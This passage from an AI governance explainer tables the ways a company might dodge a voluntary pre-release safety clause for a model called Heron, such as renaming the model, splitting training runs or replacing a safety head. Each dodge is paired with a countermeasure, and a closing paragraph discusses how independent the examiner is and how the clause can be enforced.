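| Renaming the step | Customers get Heron as "research participants" | Define release by who can use the model for their own purposes |
| Renaming the model | Heron becomes "Egret" after a little extra training, and the new clause applies to it | Treat any model built from Heron's weights as Heron |
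| Splitting the run | Ten small runs, each too small to count as frontier training | Add up all the training a model has received |
| Starving the dissenter | The test results arrive on day nine | Start the ten days when the dissenter confirms that the material is complete |
| Choosing the signatories | The company replaces a cautious head of safety before the case is ready | Require the board's committee to approve the replacement |
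| Turning down the alarm | Engineers reclassify serious alerts as routine ones | Let the examiner check a random sample of routine alerts |
| Pleading an emergency | A rival launches, and the board suspends the clause | Require a public notice and the examiner's agreement before any suspension |

The examiner has the most power under this clause, so the company's choice of examiner matters more than most of the wording. If Heron's makers pay the examiner and can hire another next year, the examiner has a reason to sign. A regulator or an industry body could appoint the examiner and collect the fee instead. Even then, the board can repeal a voluntary clause just before launch, unless the company has put it in a contract or licence that someone else can enforce.
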